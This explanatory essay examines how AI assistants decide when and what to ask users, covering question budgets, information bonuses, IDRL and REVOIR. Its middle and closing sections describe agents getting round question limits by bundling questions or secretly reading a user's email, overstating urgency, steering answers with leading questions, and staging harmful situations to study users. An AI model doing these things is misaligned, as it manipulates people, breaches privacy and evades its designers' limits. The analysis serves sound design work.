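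### Spending a fixed budget

A question budget doesn't require anyone to convert attention into bits, and it guarantees a limit that a person can understand. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, use one in an assistant that remembers a user's preferences. When new text contradicts its memory, the assistant has to decide whether she has changed her mind or someone has planted a false preference in a document. If it is too uncertain, it asks her. The researchers set the uncertainty threshold so that it would ask in at most one in twelve interactions (8.3%).

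In tests on simulated conversations, the assistant asked a question in 7.8% of interactions. According to the test's labels, 79% of its questions were needed, but it asked only 70% of the questions it should have, which implies that about 8.8% of interactions needed one. Even an assistant that asked exactly when needed would have slightly exceeded the budget. But the budget explains only a small part of the shortfall. Most of the missed questions were missed because the assistant asked at the wrong times.

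An agent with an information bonus might use the same budget very differently. Suppose the ticket assistant may ask only one question. With a bonus of 1.5 per bit, it chooses the ticket question over any yes/no trivia, and the user gets the full benefit. But once it can ask about the sixteen cuisines, it will ask about those instead if the bonus is above about 0.96 per bit. It then has to guess which ticket to buy, and the user nets an average of 6, compared with 9 if it had asked about the ticket and 7 if it had not been allowed any questions.

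With a larger budget, the agent would ask the ticket question, but if it had the bonus, it would also use up the remaining questions. An agent that asks only to improve its decisions leaves part of its budget unused when the task is clear. An assistant that always reaches its limit, even on easy tasks, is therefore worth investigating.

### Getting round a limit

An agent could also stay within a limit while taking more of a person's time or privacy than the designer intended. The cases below are inferred from incentives. None of the studies in this section tested its limit on an agent with an information bonus.

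The agent could reduce the penalty per question by putting several questions in one message. If the penalty is 1 per message, a message with ten yes/no questions yields up to 10 bits for the same penalty as a single question, so the bonus needed to make asking worthwhile can fall from 1 per bit to 0.1. Deng and colleagues' clarifier had a similar loophole, because its simulated customers told it everything in reply to any question. Limiting the form of the answer would help, since a choice between two options can't carry more than one bit.

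Bundling questions is sometimes legitimate. Wang and colleagues note that people often check in on their agents for a while and answer several questions at once, which may suit them better than ten interruptions. Their model charges separately for interrupting the person and for her answer, and a designer could charge for a bundle the same way. If each charge is 0.5, a single yes/no question costs 1, but adding one to a message the agent was going to send anyway costs only 0.5. The agent would then add a trivial question for half the learning bonus it would otherwise need.

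An agent can also get around a limit on questions by watching the person instead. With a bonus of 0.5 per bit and a penalty of 1 per question, it isn't worth asking a user whether she prefers tea to coffee. Finding the answer in her shopping receipts earns the same 0.5 with no penalty. The shared-attention model does penalize searches, but only for computing and tool use, not for the loss of privacy when an agent reads someone's email.

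Watching people is often more considerate than asking them questions. LookOut learned from how people handled their email, and Horvitz recommends that systems continue to learn by observing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot learns at least as much when it studies a person's demonstrations before asking questions as when it asks first, because a demonstration is equally informative at any time and helps the robot choose better questions. But the same argument applies to anything an agent can observe about a person, whether or not she wants it to look. A limit that covered every query would have to count the records the agent opens and the situations it stages, as well as the messages it sends.

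### When the limit blocks a vital question

A strict limit can also prevent a question that the user would have wanted. Suppose an assistant may ask one question a day. In the morning it has a question that would leave the user better off by 2, after allowing for her time. There is a 10% chance that something more serious will come up later that day, such as a change to a non-refundable booking, and asking about that would leave her better off by 50. If the assistant asks in the morning, she gains 2. If it waits, she gains an expected 5, but on nine days out of ten it asks nothing. With no limit, her expected gain would be 7.

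An information bonus makes it harder for the assistant to save the day's question for later. With a bonus of 2 per bit, a morning question with sixteen equally likely answers is worth 7 to the assistant after subtracting for the user's time, while waiting is worth about 5, so the assistant would use the day's question to ask about her taste in food.

The simulations of shared attention also show that asking too few questions can raise costs substantially. When the person was always available, agents that had to search once before asking incurred costs 56% above the optimum, while agents that always asked were only 6% above it. When she was available a quarter of the time, always asking was 60% above the optimum. Wang and colleagues also tested their own method with an estimate that overstated how busy the person was. Its average cost rose by less than 1%, but in the worst case it was 10%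 above the optimum. A question limit that suits a person's busy periods can therefore be too strict when she has more time.

Designers could exempt some questions from the budget, such as requests for permission to spend money or delete files. The exemption would need to depend on the action involved, not on how urgent the agent considers the question, because an agent with an information bonus would gain by overstating the urgency. Such an agent would also have little reason to invent requests for permission when the person nearly always agrees, since the answers would give it little information.

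An assistant that has used up its question budget can sometimes do something safer than guess. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. The assistant built by Hossain and colleagues can set a doubtful claim aside so that it doesn't affect replies, then delete it after about two weeks if nothing confirms it. Neither approach helps when the decision can't wait and a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

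## Asking only what could change the action

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks, but doesn't make them useful. To make them more useful, a designer can have the agent rank questions by *decision relevance*, the degree to which an answer could change which action is best. The expected value of information measures this exactly for an agent choosing between two tickets. It is much harder to calculate for a robot with thousands of possible behaviours, so researchers have looked for workable substitutes.

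### Comparing plans instead of learning everything

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that collects food for a person. It can take only four steps, more food is always better, and it doesn't know how much she likes each of four foods. A robot that wanted to learn all her tastes equally well would ask her to rate all four. But only two routes could be best, and both collect the cherry and miss the pear. Her opinion of those two foods can't affect the choice, so the robot only needs her to rate the apple and the corn.

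Their method, IDRL, finds such questions in five steps:

1. The agent draws several reward functions at random from its belief, so that the more probable ones come up more often.
2. It works out the best policy for each one. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and these policies become the candidates.
3. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return it is most uncertain about, where the return is the total reward a policy earns.
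4. It asks the question whose answer should tell it most about that difference.
5. It updates its belief and starts again.

When the questions end, the agent adopts the policy that is best for its average estimate of the reward.

The third and fourth steps use the *difference* between two returns because anything the two plans share cancels out. The robot would learn a lot about what each route is worth from a rating for the cherry, but that rating would raise or lower both by the same amount. Lindner and colleagues considered asking about which policy is best instead, but rejected this because it is hard to compute and because an agent would then work to separate policies that are almost equally good. In the models they use, the most uncertain difference is the one with the largest variance, so the agent considers choices that could matter a great deal before those that could matter only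 slightly.

The ticket assistant's candidate actions are buying the train ticket and buying the plane ticket. The user's taste in tea and her favourite cuisine don't affect the difference in value between them, so questions about either score zero, however many bits of information the answers would provide. If the paperclip robot knows that θ is above 5/9, making ninety paperclips is the best action for every θ it draws. It then has only one candidate left, so it has nothing to ask.

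In the clearest test, two simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated clips of their behaviour. The table gives their regret after 20 ratings, so lower is better.

| How the robot chose its questions | Swimming robot | Ant-like robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidates chosen only once | 7.6 | 12 |

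Seeking information about the reward in general did no better than asking at random. IDRL asked first about places near the start, where the robot was moving at the time, and then about other places as the robot learned to reach them. Its advantage didn't depend on a more accurate estimate of the whole reward function.

IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving simulator, it was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few of them.

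Lindner and colleagues also warn that IDRL learns what it needs for a single environment, so what it learns may not carry over to others. If tomorrow's route passes the pear, the robot still won't know whether she likes pears. Alice's flight-booking agent had the same trouble with overnight flights. They suggest looking for policies that do well across a range of environments, which again requires the designer to say roughly which environments the agent will face.

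IDRL also has no built-in way to tell when a relevant question isn't worth asking. An assistant that is 95% sure the user wants the train is still unsure of the difference between the tickets, so it would ask, even though her answer is worth 0.5 and the effort of answering counts as 1. Taking effort into account doesn't make a question relevant, either. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that learns to avoid side effects such as breaking vases, and that considers a person's effort when it chooses what kind of feedback to request. But the robot draws at least one situation from every group of similar situations, so it can ask about a vase that it would never pass.

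### Acting first and asking later

An agent that uses IDRL asks all its questions before it settles on a policy. The alternative is *assistance*, as in the title of the NeurIPS talk *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In assistance, the agent learns and acts in a single process, as the robot does in an assistance game, so it can start work and put off a question until the answer matters. According to the LessWrong post *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, one can prove that such an agent has an incentive to ask questions only as they become relevant and to favour plans that keep options open.

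In the post's example, a baker sends a sous-chef to market for pie ingredients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each interruption lowers the baker's utility by 1, and that the market has both cherries and plums on half of all days and only one of them on the rest. A sous-chef who always asks before leaving lowers her utility by 1 a day. One who goes first and phones only if the market has both fruits lowers it by 0.5 a day on average and brings back the same fruit. A sous-chef who has no idea which fruit she prefers and gets an information bonus above 1 per bit would phone every day, even when the market has only one fruit.

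Waiting is also risky, because the baker may not pick up. If she answers only half the calls and the wrong pie is worth 8 less to her, phoning from the market loses an average of 1.25 a day, including the loss from wrong pies, and asking before leaving is better. An agent therefore has to weigh the chance that a question will become unnecessary against the chance that nobody will be there to answer it.

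Robots can similarly choose when to ask questions while they work. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) propose a robot that occasionally shows a person two possible actions and asks which is better. It chooses what to ask and when based on the expected value of the answer.

### Language models that weigh their questions

Dong and colleagues' assistant takes the stakes into account by asking a question only when the question's estimated value exceeds a penalty. In one of two conversations chosen as illustrations, a model had to guess an animal for a reward of 1, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. After eight questions it was only 55% confident, but the estimated value of another question did not exceed the penalty, so it stopped and guessed correctly. A rule requiring 90% confidence would have kept it asking until the seventeenth question.

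In the other conversation, a model was diagnosing an illness for a reward of 10 points. After nine questions it was 90% confident in the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, and the confidence rule would have stopped the questioning there. But a 10% chance of error meant an expected loss of 1 point, and Dong and colleagues' method valued the next question at 0.70. The model asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

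How many questions the method saved varied by task. When choosing flights, with a penalty of 0.01, it earned an average reward of 0.36 after 1.5 questions, the same reward as an agent that always asked four. In online shopping, it did no better than the best confidence rule and asked as many questions.

It lost its advantage when the penalty for asking questions rose. In the combined animal and illness test, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. Dong and colleagues had tuned most of the alternatives on the same test, which favors those alternatives, but never asking requires no tuning. An agent that correctly estimated the value of its questions would not, on average, do worse than one that asked none, so the model must have overestimated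 how much the answers would help.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing usefulness with information gain in a single agent. Its agent, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean, simulate the user's replies to possible questions, and score the response it would then give. REVOIR asks a question when the expected improvement in its response exceeds the user's burden of reading and answering. A second version differs only in valuing questions by their information gain. A third asks questions until its uncertainty has fallen far enough.

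The researchers tested all three on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of about the same quality as REVOIR's, but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. Nobody had trained those versions to value information, so the experiment doesn't show how a bonus for information affects an agent's motives.

When users in the same experiments could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions. With a small model, it was the only method for which the total number of questions and corrections also fell. But acting first isn't always better for the user. Suppose the ticket assistant buys a train ticket without asking, and having to correct a mistake reduces the value to her by 1. The result is worth 7 + 2.7q on average, where q is the chance that she notices a wrong ticket. Asking first is worth 9, so acting first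 is better only if she would catch at least 74% of the mistakes and the assistant can undo the booking.

REVOIR also planned cooking tasks for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With no examples of other people's tastes, it satisfied about 50% of these preferences, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it hadn't met. An earlier model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

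### Finding what earlier teaching missed

An agent can also choose its questions by looking for gaps in what a person has already taught it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot first learns from demonstrations. Someone showing the robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to people.

The robot sorts the features of the task into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it inferred about those taught poorly, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table, hardly matter. The designer has put relevance into the robot's beliefs instead of its scoring rule, so the robot still picks comparisons by ordinary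 information gain. Because it is no longer unsure about the apple, it expects to learn little from asking about it.

In simulation, the robot's final behaviour was on average 13% better than with the standard method after five comparisons and 11% better after ten. In a study with twelve people, Merker and colleagues also tested telling each person which feature the robot was unsure about. The adjusted belief and the explanation each improved what the robot learned, and the explanation made questions easier to answer. But participants didn't significantly prefer the explanation, and some wanted to balance the features themselves.

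The simulations give their objection some support. When only one feature was missing, explained questions helped at first and then made the results worse, because the robot couldn't learn from answers about people alone how much distance from a person is worth giving up to keep the mug away from the laptop. The sorting can also go wrong. If the robot decides she taught a feature poorly when she taught it well, it discards correct information and has to ask for it again. The study with people didn't test this, because the researchers gave the robot the correct groups.

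### Questions that never come up

An agent that asks only to improve its decisions will ask too little if it doesn't realize that it could be wrong. Consider a user who tells an assistant to delete some old drafts. Deleting them is worth 10 to her, unless one is the only copy of something she needs, in which case it is worth −100. If there is a 5% chance of that, deleting without asking is worth 4.5 on average. Asking first raises this to 9.5, a gain of 5, which outweighs the burden on her of only 1.

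An agent that could consider only a few possibilities might never discover this. If it drew five independent samples from its belief, all five would be harmless 77% of the time, and it would then value the question at zero. REVOIR also keeps five possibilities when it answers factual questions, but a language model proposes them, so they may include a rare but serious case that random sampling would miss, or leave out a common one.

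The form of a question can also hide an option. Dong and colleagues allow only questions with a fixed set of answers, to keep the calculation manageable. If the assistant asks "train or plane?", a user who would rather join her meeting by video can't say so, and either answer makes the assistant more confident that she wants to travel. A designer could let the agent ask open questions and reserve some probability for "something else". But to calculate the value of such a question, the agent needs some estimate of how badly its current plan would serve a preference it hasn't thought of.

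More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini without their method at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked for very little clarification. They think the model spent the extra effort on writing a better answer instead of considering whether it had understood the request. Failing to ask a necessary question is also harder for a reviewer to spot than asking a needless one, because it leaves no trace in the transcript unless the user complains.

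### Questions that matter only together

Some questions, like the repeated ticket question, are useful only as part of a plan, but most of these methods look just one question ahead. Suppose a user needs to get to the airport. She should take a taxi if she has heavy luggage and is in a hurry, and the train otherwise. Each condition has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so choosing the train without asking has an expected value of 7.5.

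If the assistant asks about luggage and the user has none, the train is certainly right and worth 10. If she has some, the train and the taxi are equally likely to be right, so either is worth 5. The average is still 7.5, so the luggage question is worth nothing on its own. The same is true of the question about time, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead asks neither. But if it asked about luggage, and then about time only if she had some, it would always choose correctly. It would ask 1.5 questions on average, so if each question subtracted 1 from the value, the user would net 8.5.

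An information bonus above 1 per bit would make the assistant ask about luggage, which counts in the bonus's favour, but it would also make the assistant ask about tea. IDRL's measure does better here than either alternative, because the luggage answer carries 0.31 bit about the difference between the train and the taxi, while the tea answer carries none. A designer could therefore give a bonus only for information about that difference. But the bonus would have to exceed about 3.2 per bit for the assistant to ask about luggage, and at that rate an assistant already 95% sure that someone wanted the train would still ask her about it.

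The more direct solution is to plan further ahead, but the computation required grows quickly. With five possible questions and two possible answers to each, an agent has 10 futures to consider one question ahead, 100 two ahead and 1,000 three ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted for this reason. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most earlier work on assistance games used small grids and about ten or fewer possible values for the hidden preferences.

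Even IDRL, which doesn't plan several questions ahead, took about 40 hours on each corridor task, compared with two or three hours for the simpler methods. Choosing the candidates only once cut this to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the ant-like one, but led to the higher regret in the table. A machine's time usually costs less than a person's, so the computation may be worth it during training, but it is harder to justify when a user is waiting for a reply.

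### Steering the answer

An agent with no information bonus can still gain by influencing what people tell it. For example, the ticket assistant might be scored on whether it delivers what the user *said* she wanted. Train bookings always succeed, but one plane booking in five fails and scores nothing. If the assistant asks a neutral question, 70% of users say "train" and 30% say "plane", and it scores 9.4 on average. If it asks, "You'd like the train, wouldn't you?", and 90% say yes, it scores 9.8. But a fifth of all users have agreed to a train when they wanted to fly. Judged by what users wanted, the leading question lowers the average score from 9.4 to 7.8.

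Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the shared reward in an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive. They are right in this example, because an assistant that maximized her actual reward, and knew how its wording affected her answers, would ask the neutral question. But a designer can't see that reward outside a simulation, so training has to rely on signals such as what people say, choose or accept. An assistant that learns to increase those signals can learn to steer its users.

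If a leading question changed what a person wanted, and not just what she said, the assistant's learning would be riggable, and even an assistant scored on her actual wishes could raise its score by asking it. Restricting the assistant to useful questions doesn't prevent this, because a leading question can be very useful to the assistant.

### When many decisions depend on one person

An agent that gets no bonus for learning and asks only to improve its decision avoids the most obvious failures of valuing inquiry for its own sake. It has no reason to work through endless trivia, keep watching answers it knows are random, or delay a booking to prolong the conversation.

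An agent that asks only questions that could change its action may still pester people, depending on the query cost, which none of these studies of language models measured. In the cooking tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it at 0.0005 because the methods they were comparing against ignored query costs. With that setting, a question is worth asking if it raises the share of satisfied preferences by more than 0.05 percentage points.

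The assistant may also still provoke people, because an experiment on a person may be useful. An assistant with a million users might learn something from one of them that improved results by an average of 0.00001 per user, which is too little for anyone to notice but adds up to 10. Asking her would leave her 1 worse off, so the assistant would ask, even if her answer made no difference to her own bookings. If it could learn the answer only by staging the clash between her friend's birthday dinner and a work deadline, it would do so, even though that would leave her 5 worse off. When an assistant has enough later decisions to improve, almost any fact about a person is relevant to at least one decision.

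A designer could prevent this by having the assistant count only the benefits to the user it studies. The assistant would then have to ask a user's permission before studying her for the sake of others, and she could refuse.
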